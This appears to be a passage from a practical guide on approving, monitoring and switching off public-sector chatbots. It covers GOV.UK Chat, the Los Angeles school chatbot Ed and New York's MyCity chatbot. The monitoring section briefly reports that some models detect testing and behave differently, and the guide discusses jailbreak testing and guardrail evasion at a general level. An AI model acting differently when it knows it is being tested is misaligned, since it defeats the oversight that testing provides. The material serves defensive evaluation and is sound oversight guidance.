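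The library should publish the approved version, the test dates, the kinds of fault still open, the signer's name and the expiry date, but leave out anything that would help an attacker repeat a fault. Before a public pilot in 2024, DSIT admitted that jailbreaking GOV.UK Chat "remains a possibility" despite its safeguards. This showed the public that the government knew about the risk, without giving attackers anything they could use.

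### How a temporary approval becomes permanent

Suppose the library starts its three-month pilot with a medium fault open, on condition that a librarian reads 50 conversations a week. In the second month, people without an invitation complain, so the library admits everyone. The librarian changes jobs and nobody takes over the reading. The vendor postpones the repair because nobody has complained about the fault. By the end of the year, the chatbot handles 40,000 conversations a month under an approval meant for 500 people, although nobody decided that this was safe.

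This happens because keeping the chatbot running requires no decision, while stopping it means disappointing patrons. With an expiry date, keeping the chatbot's full access requires a decision. On 30 September, its login to the loans system stops working unless the official signs again, and it then answers only from public pages. Patrons can still get opening hours and renew their books on the library's website, so the official can let the approval lapse without leaving them with nothing.

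The library should require new evidence, such as a retest, for each renewal and limit the number of renewals. The US Defense Department's former rules normally limited an interim approval to 180 days and consecutive interim approvals to 360 days in total. US federal authorizations can also list events that trigger an early review. For the library, the most important trigger is a material change.

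### GOV.UK Chat's staged pilots

GDS opened its chatbot to the public over more than two years:

| Stage | Who could use it | What GDS reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, three internal phases | Government staff | Red teaming found some weaknesses, and GDS added safeguards |
| 2023, first outside tests | A dozen people, then 1,000 invited users | Nearly 70% of those surveyed found it useful, but it wasn't accurate enough |
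| From November 2024, website pilot | 10,136 people | They asked 23,838 questions |
| October 2025, app pilot | 641 people | They asked 2,670 questions in four weeks |
| 26 March 2026, soft launch | All users of the GOV.UK app, without publicity | More than 7,800 people used it before the official launch |
| 14 May 2026, official launch | The same, with publicity | Performance had matched the last pilot |

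Before each of the 2023 phases, the team decided what it wanted to learn, and it used the results to choose the next step. It also published the disappointing accuracy result, not just the finding that users were satisfied. The website pilot appeared only on selected business pages and used a waiting list, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS) in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). After making significant changes, GDS went back to a much smaller group for the app pilot. Hargrove's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) explains that the soft launch let GDS watch ordinary use before it advertised the service.

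The security evidence is weaker than the staging. GDS says users made 508 jailbreak attempts in the two public pilots and the guardrails stopped them all. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3 ÷ 508, about 0.6%. But GDS could count only the attempts it recognised, so a successful one that nobody noticed would be missing from the counts of both the attempts and the successes. The testers also had ties to the project. A minister told UK Parliament that the team worked on guardrails and red teaming with the AI Security Institute, which belongs to the same department as GDS, and with Anthropic, which supplies the model.

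GOV.UK Chat launched with known accessibility faults. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that the app's accessibility statement listed several, including that Android users could not select individual links in the chatbot's answers from an external keyboard. The government had not confirmed any repairs when the article appeared. Publishing the faults let people with disabilities know what to expect, but a remediation record would also have given them a date for the repairs. The chatbot was still labelled "experimental" after its official launch, which warned users but didn't oblige anyone to review the approval.

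### The Los Angeles school chatbot

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, unveiled a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. Ed was meant to answer questions from students and parents about topics like grades, so it needed access to student records, which GOV.UK Chat never had. The district hired AllHere, a Boston startup with limited AI experience, under contracts worth about $6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho's big bet on AI imploded at L.A. schools* (2026) reports that only a small number of schools tried Ed, each with a sample of students and parents. Within three months of the unveiling, AllHere had laid off most of its staff, and the district soon switched Ed off. The district had paid about $3 million, which it says was for work AllHere delivered.

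The complaints about data came from Chris Whiteley, AllHere's former senior director of software engineering. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports his allegations that Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant, and shared it unnecessarily with other companies. Whiteley also said seven of every eight requests went to servers abroad. He had warned the district and state officials, and said none of them replied.

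Those claims remain allegations. AllHere denied them, according to the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho. *Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that Whiteley himself knew of no breach that had exposed anyone's data. *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) reported that the district's inspector general had opened an inquiry.

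The criminal case against AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, concerns alleged investor fraud, not the chatbot's security. Federal prosecutors charged her in November 2024. They allege that she claimed revenue of about $3.7 million for 2020 when the company had earned about $11,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*). She has pleaded not guilty. The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned, according to Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure*.

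Whiteley's main claim was easy to test before launch. He said that even "Hello" made Ed gather all the available information about a student and their family. A tester could have typed "Hello" from an invented student's account and read what the system sent to the model. If it included the student's grades, the tester would have recorded the fault as high or critical, whether or not anyone had stolen the data.

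Testing would not have kept AllHere in business. A district official defended the choice of company by citing favourable press coverage, which is poor evidence of financial health. Audited accounts would have been better evidence, although fraud could have deceived the district as it allegedly deceived investors. Launch conditions should therefore also require that the public body can manage without the vendor. The library, for example, should confirm that it can switch off the chatbot, recover its data and renew loans another way.

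The public has learned little about how the district made its decisions. Carvalho promised a task force of independent experts in July 2024, but Fortune (2026) found no public announcements about it since. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that an outside law firm reviewed the choice of AllHere and found no red flags (*LAUSD Supt. Carvalho breaks silence on FBI raid of his home, office*, 2026). That review was narrow and did not examine any ties between Carvalho and the people promoting AllHere. In March 2026 the district was still declining to release any internal review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone tested Ed's handling of data before the launch, or who accepted the risk.

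The district's later decision to restrict AI was also poorly documented. School board members learned at a committee meeting in September 2026 that administrators had barred all students from using generative AI on district devices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026). One member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the policy but was uncomfortable that the board had not authorised it, and said the district should publicise it.

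## Monitoring the chatbot after launch

The library director's approval covers only one version of the chatbot, which will soon change. The supplier retires the model, the vendor adjusts the instructions and filters, and librarians add documents. Attackers also learn methods that nobody knew about when the library wrote its acceptance test.

Even an unchanged chatbot can behave unexpectedly. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that tests before launch usually take place in controlled conditions, which can't reproduce everything real users do. They add that some models can detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

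### How soon a model disappears

OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after releasing it. At that pace, a three-year chatbot contract will outlast at least one model and probably two.

OpenAI gave customers six months' notice before retiring GPT-5, but it changed the recommended replacement before the notice period ended. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol in August and GPT-6.1 Sol by November, so a vendor that started testing early might have tested the wrong model. For GPT-4.1 and several versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI gave three months' notice. It promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, and the list gives no reason for the shorter period.

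Suppliers also retire the tools around a model. On 30 November OpenAI is closing a platform for running tests and a feature for storing reusable prompts. A vendor that kept its system instructions in that feature has to move them, and could change them by accident.

Many vendors get their models through a cloud company such as Microsoft, which normally retires a model 18 months after launch and doesn't grant extensions. On Microsoft's standard plans, the customer can have the chatbot switched to a new model as soon as there is a new default, or only when the old one retires. The customer can also refuse automatic upgrades, but then the chatbot stops working on the retirement date. For a chatbot that reads borrowers' accounts, stopping is safer than running on a model that nobody has tested.

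Automatic upgrades can leave two public bodies that bought the same chatbot with different models. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Microsoft says it moved standard deployments in its commercial cloud to GPT-5.1 and those in its government cloud to GPT-4.1.

In the government cloud, customers have only about 30 days to test a replacement model before the old one is retired. The library's acceptance test takes about two weeks, which leaves about two weeks for repairs. Microsoft sends retirement warnings to the owner of the cloud account, usually the vendor, so the library will learn of them only if the contract requires the vendor to pass them on.

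### Which changes call for which test

TAIRC advises buyers to decide before the first change which kinds of change require notice, a regression test or a new approval. A regression test repeats earlier tests to see whether something that used to work has broken. A short regression test for the library could consist of 30 attacks, 60 harmless questions and the attacks that exposed each fault the vendor has repaired. A full retest repeats the whole acceptance test with attacks the vendor hasn't seen.

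| Change | What the library does |
|---|---|
| A librarian corrects the opening hours | Checks the answer |
| The vendor rewords the instructions or adjusts a filter | Short regression test |
| The library adds documents that only its staff can edit | Short regression test |
| The vendor replaces the model or the guardrail | Full retest |
| The chatbot starts reading text that outsiders can edit | Full retest, with hostile text in that source |
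| The library adds a language | Full retest in that language |
| The vendor changes how the plugin handles conversation history | Full retest, and an outside tester examines the plugin |
| The chatbot gets a payment tool or a login with wider access | New audit of that connection and everything it can reach |
| An attacker reaches a patron's record | Outside retest after the repair, and a new audit if the cause is unclear |
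| Nothing has changed for a year | Full retest with new attacks |

The last row follows Keefner's advice to red team at least once a year and after any major change to the model, instructions or connections. For riskier services, he suggests light tests after each significant update and deeper ones every month or quarter. He presents no data to support these intervals, and Rao and colleagues list the best frequency as an open question.

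If a vendor adjusts its filters every week, the library could be testing constantly. The vendor can combine routine changes into one monthly release, but it shouldn't delay an urgent security repair until the library is ready. The library can run the short test the day after such a repair.

### A monthly routine

Software should alert someone at once if spending passes a daily limit, if an invented patron's record appears in an answer, or if one session tries to open several accounts. The other checks can be monthly.

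The table below estimates how long monitoring takes if the guardrail raises about 440 alarms a month, 40 of them real, as in the earlier example with a 1% false alarm rate. The times per item are guesses, which the library should correct after the first month.

| Task | Amount | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun 20 old attacks and try 10 unseen ones | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask harmless questions | 60 | 1 | 1 |
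| Review alarms | 110 of 440 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Review conversations with no alarm | 200 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Check spending and tool use | | | 1 |
| Sort complaints | | | 1 |
| Write up the results | | | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **about 14** |

That is nearly two working days. Reading every alarm would raise the total to about 25 hours. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be only about 80 alarms, which staff could read in less than three hours. A lower rate therefore saves the library money as well as sparing patrons.

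Staff should first read every alarm from a conversation where the chatbot opened an account or used the renewal tool, then choose the rest of the 110-alarm sample at random.

Two or more misses among the 30 attacks in a month should lead to a full retest. A guardrail that still detects 99.2% of such attacks would miss that many in only about 2% of months, while one whose detection rate has fallen to 90% would do so in about 82% of months. The rule is less likely to detect a small decline, because a guardrail that detects 95% of attacks would trigger a retest less than half the time.

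The library can check tool use by comparing the number of renewals in the chatbot's log with the number the loans system recorded under the chatbot's login. The two should match. It can check spending by dividing the month's bill by the number of conversations. If the cost per conversation has doubled, someone may be using the chatbot to write code.

Staff should record complaints even when they seem trivial. A patron who writes "it showed me a book I never borrowed" may have seen another person's loans. The record should include the date, the patron's question, the chatbot's answer, and what staff found when they investigated.

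### Why the number of blocked attacks says little

Vendors often send customers a monthly total of blocked attacks. The total depends on two things the library doesn't know:

> attacks blocked = attacks attempted × share of attempts blocked

If the guardrail blocks 40 attacks in a month, there may have been 40 attempts, or there may have been 80 and half got through. A drop to 20 the next month could mean that attackers lost interest or that they found a way past the guardrail.

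The library can use its own attacks to estimate how many real ones get through, because it knows how many it sent. If the guardrail blocks 27 of the 30, or 90%, then 40 blocked real attacks suggest about 44 attempts, four of which got through. The 95% Wilson interval for the block rate is about 74% to 96%, so the number that got through could be anywhere from 1 or 2 to 14. Real attackers may also use methods that the library's staff haven't thought of.

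Reading random conversations is a poor way to find missed attacks because such attacks are rare. Even if the guardrail missed half of the 40 hostile conversations in a month, a random sample of 200 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one of the 20 it missed. The library should pick 100 of the 200 at random and use software to choose the other 100. The software can look for conversations where the user rephrased a refused request many times, the chatbot used a tool, or an answer was unusually long.

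The 100 randomly chosen conversations are more useful for finding wrong answers. If staff find none in a month's sample, the true share of conversations with a wrong answer is probably below about 3%. After three months with no wrong answers found, the limit falls to about 1%, provided nothing important has changed in between.

### Keeping logs without exposing patrons

An investigator wants the exact words an attacker typed, but a library has a professional duty, and often a legal one, to keep as little as possible about what its patrons ask. The American Library Association's code of ethics commits librarians to protecting each user's privacy in the information they seek or receive, which would include questions to a chatbot.

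Forty-eight US states and the District of Columbia have laws that protect library records, and the attorneys general of the other two states, Hawaii and Kentucky, have issued opinions supporting the confidentiality of these records. The laws differ in what they cover, so the county's lawyer should check whether the local law covers a chatbot vendor. California's, for example, also applies to private companies that store patrons' records for a public library. Many of the laws allow disclosure under a court order. Deleting logs on a regular schedule limits what the library can be made to hand over, although it must stop deleting relevant records once it receives such an order.

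Rao and colleagues report that practitioners are still asking how to check a system's logs without invading users' privacy. The library can reduce the problem by separating its records and keeping the most revealing ones for the shortest time.

| Record | What it contains | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Exact questions and answers, locked unless there is an incident | 7 days |
| Redacted text | Questions and answers without personal details, plus the version and the documents used | 45 days |
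| Account access | Which patrons' records the chatbot's login opened, and when | 6 months |
| Totals | Conversations, alarms, tool use and spending per day | 2 years |
| Incident file | Everything relevant to one incident | Until the case closes, and at least 90 days |

No standard prescribes these periods, and the county's rules on public records may require longer ones. The 45 days allow time for the monthly review. A library that reviews conversations every week could delete the redacted text after two weeks.

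The drawback of short retention is that if the library discovers in June that a fault has existed since January, the conversations from January will be gone. The account access record would still show whose records the chatbot opened, so the library could warn those patrons. The library can keep that record longer because it reveals much less than the patrons' questions do.

Software can reliably remove details with a fixed format, such as card numbers, but it will often miss a sentence like "my neighbour on Elm Street has just left prison", which identifies someone without naming them. Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the chatbot leaked a phone number and the software deleted it, nobody could prove the leak. The software can instead replace each number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so an investigator can see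 that a number appeared in two patrons' conversations without seeing the number itself. The key must stay secret, because someone who had it could try every possible phone number until one produced the same code.

The library should inform patrons, in a notice above the chat window, that staff read a sample of conversations. The staff should see only the redacted text, and the vendor's staff should need the library's permission to open the full text.

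### Switching the chatbot off

The library should decide in advance what will make it switch off all or part of the chatbot. The thresholds here are examples.

| Event | What to switch off | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One patron sees another's record | The loans connection, at once | Any member of staff on duty |
| The chatbot changes a loan without consent | The loans connection, at once | Any member of staff on duty |
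| An answer repeats text that an attacker planted | The source of that text | The web manager |
| Spending reaches twice the normal daily amount | New conversations until someone has looked | Software, automatically |
| More than 5 of 100 random conversations contain a wrong answer | The affected subjects, or the whole chatbot if the errors are spread widely | The library director |

Staff shouldn't need permission to disconnect accounts, because an unnecessary shutdown does much less harm than a continuing leak. The chatbot also runs at night, when nobody is at the desk, so someone at the county's IT department or the vendor must be on call, or the software must be able to cut the loans connection automatically.

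After stopping the harm, the library should preserve the evidence before the vendor repairs anything. It should first suspend the automatic deletion of logs and tell the vendor to do the same. An investigator will need:

- the full text of the conversations, with times
- the version of the model, instructions and filters
- the documents the chatbot retrieved
- the guardrail's decisions and every request to a tool
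- the loans system's own record of what the chatbot's login did

One person should make the copies, note the time and keep a digital fingerprint of each file.

The library should tell its director and the county's IT security staff, privacy officer and lawyer on the same day. If the county has cyber insurance, the policy may also require prompt notice to the insurer. Every US state has a data breach notification law. Some set a deadline, such as 30 or 60 days, while others require notice without unreasonable delay. These laws mainly cover names combined with things like Social Security or bank account numbers, so a leaked borrowing record may not trigger them. The library should tell the affected patrons anyway, ideally within a few days, because only they know what harm the disclosure could do. Under EU and UK data protection law, a public body must generally notify the regulator within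 72 hours of discovering a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

Patrons will still have questions while the chatbot is off. If only 5% of the 40,000 monthly conversations became phone calls, the library would get 2,000 extra calls a month, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each. A page with answers to the most common questions would prevent many of these calls. If the fault affects only the loans connection, the chatbot can keep answering from public pages.

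Staff should practise the shutdown at least once a year by switching off the chatbot for an hour. This may uncover problems, for example that the only person who knew the password has left. After a real incident, the chatbot should go back online only when someone has retested the repair and the official who approved the launch has signed off again.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City kept a chatbot running for nearly two years after journalists showed that it gave harmful answers. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. In March 2024, The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot told employers they could take workers' tips and told landlords they could discriminate by source of income. No attacker was involved, but the city had to decide whether to keep the chatbot running, as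 it would have after a security fault.

Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but left it on the city's website, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). He promised to fix the problems, and the city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the chatbot answered yes when reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice. The city later improved some answers and seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would take.

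In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general government services, although it was still officially a "beta" product. Officials told auditors that they had no plans to end the beta phase. The label was a warning to users that the chatbot was unfinished, but it did not require the city to finish or remove the chatbot by a set date.

New York City's technology office monitored the chatbot, produced weekly reports and claimed an accuracy of 95 to 99%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office had based this figure on a count of recorded prompts. When the auditors used the number of questions people had asked instead, accuracy for August 2025 was between 84.8 and 92.7%. The office's report for that month recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors got different answers when they asked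 the same question twice, and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

The two sides also disagreed about complaints. Of 70 people who rated an answer in July and August 2025, 50 (71%) gave it a thumbs down. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, counting everyone who didn't click as satisfied. The 71% may be too high, since unhappy users are probably more likely to click. A random sample of conversations, read by someone outside the office, would have given a better estimate than either.

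The auditors recommended red teaming to look for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The office rejected the recommendation, saying it already ran such tests, but the evidence it provided was a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

The city closed the chatbot only after a change of mayor, and did so to save money. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the earlier news reports, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February it was offline, and its page said the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. Neither The Markup nor the comptroller mentions an error rate that would have required officials to close it sooner.

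A 2025 City Council law could give someone outside the technology office a reason to ask for such a rule. It requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of the city's algorithmic tools and to set up a process for complaints and corrective action. The office was due by June 2026, and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of the office.
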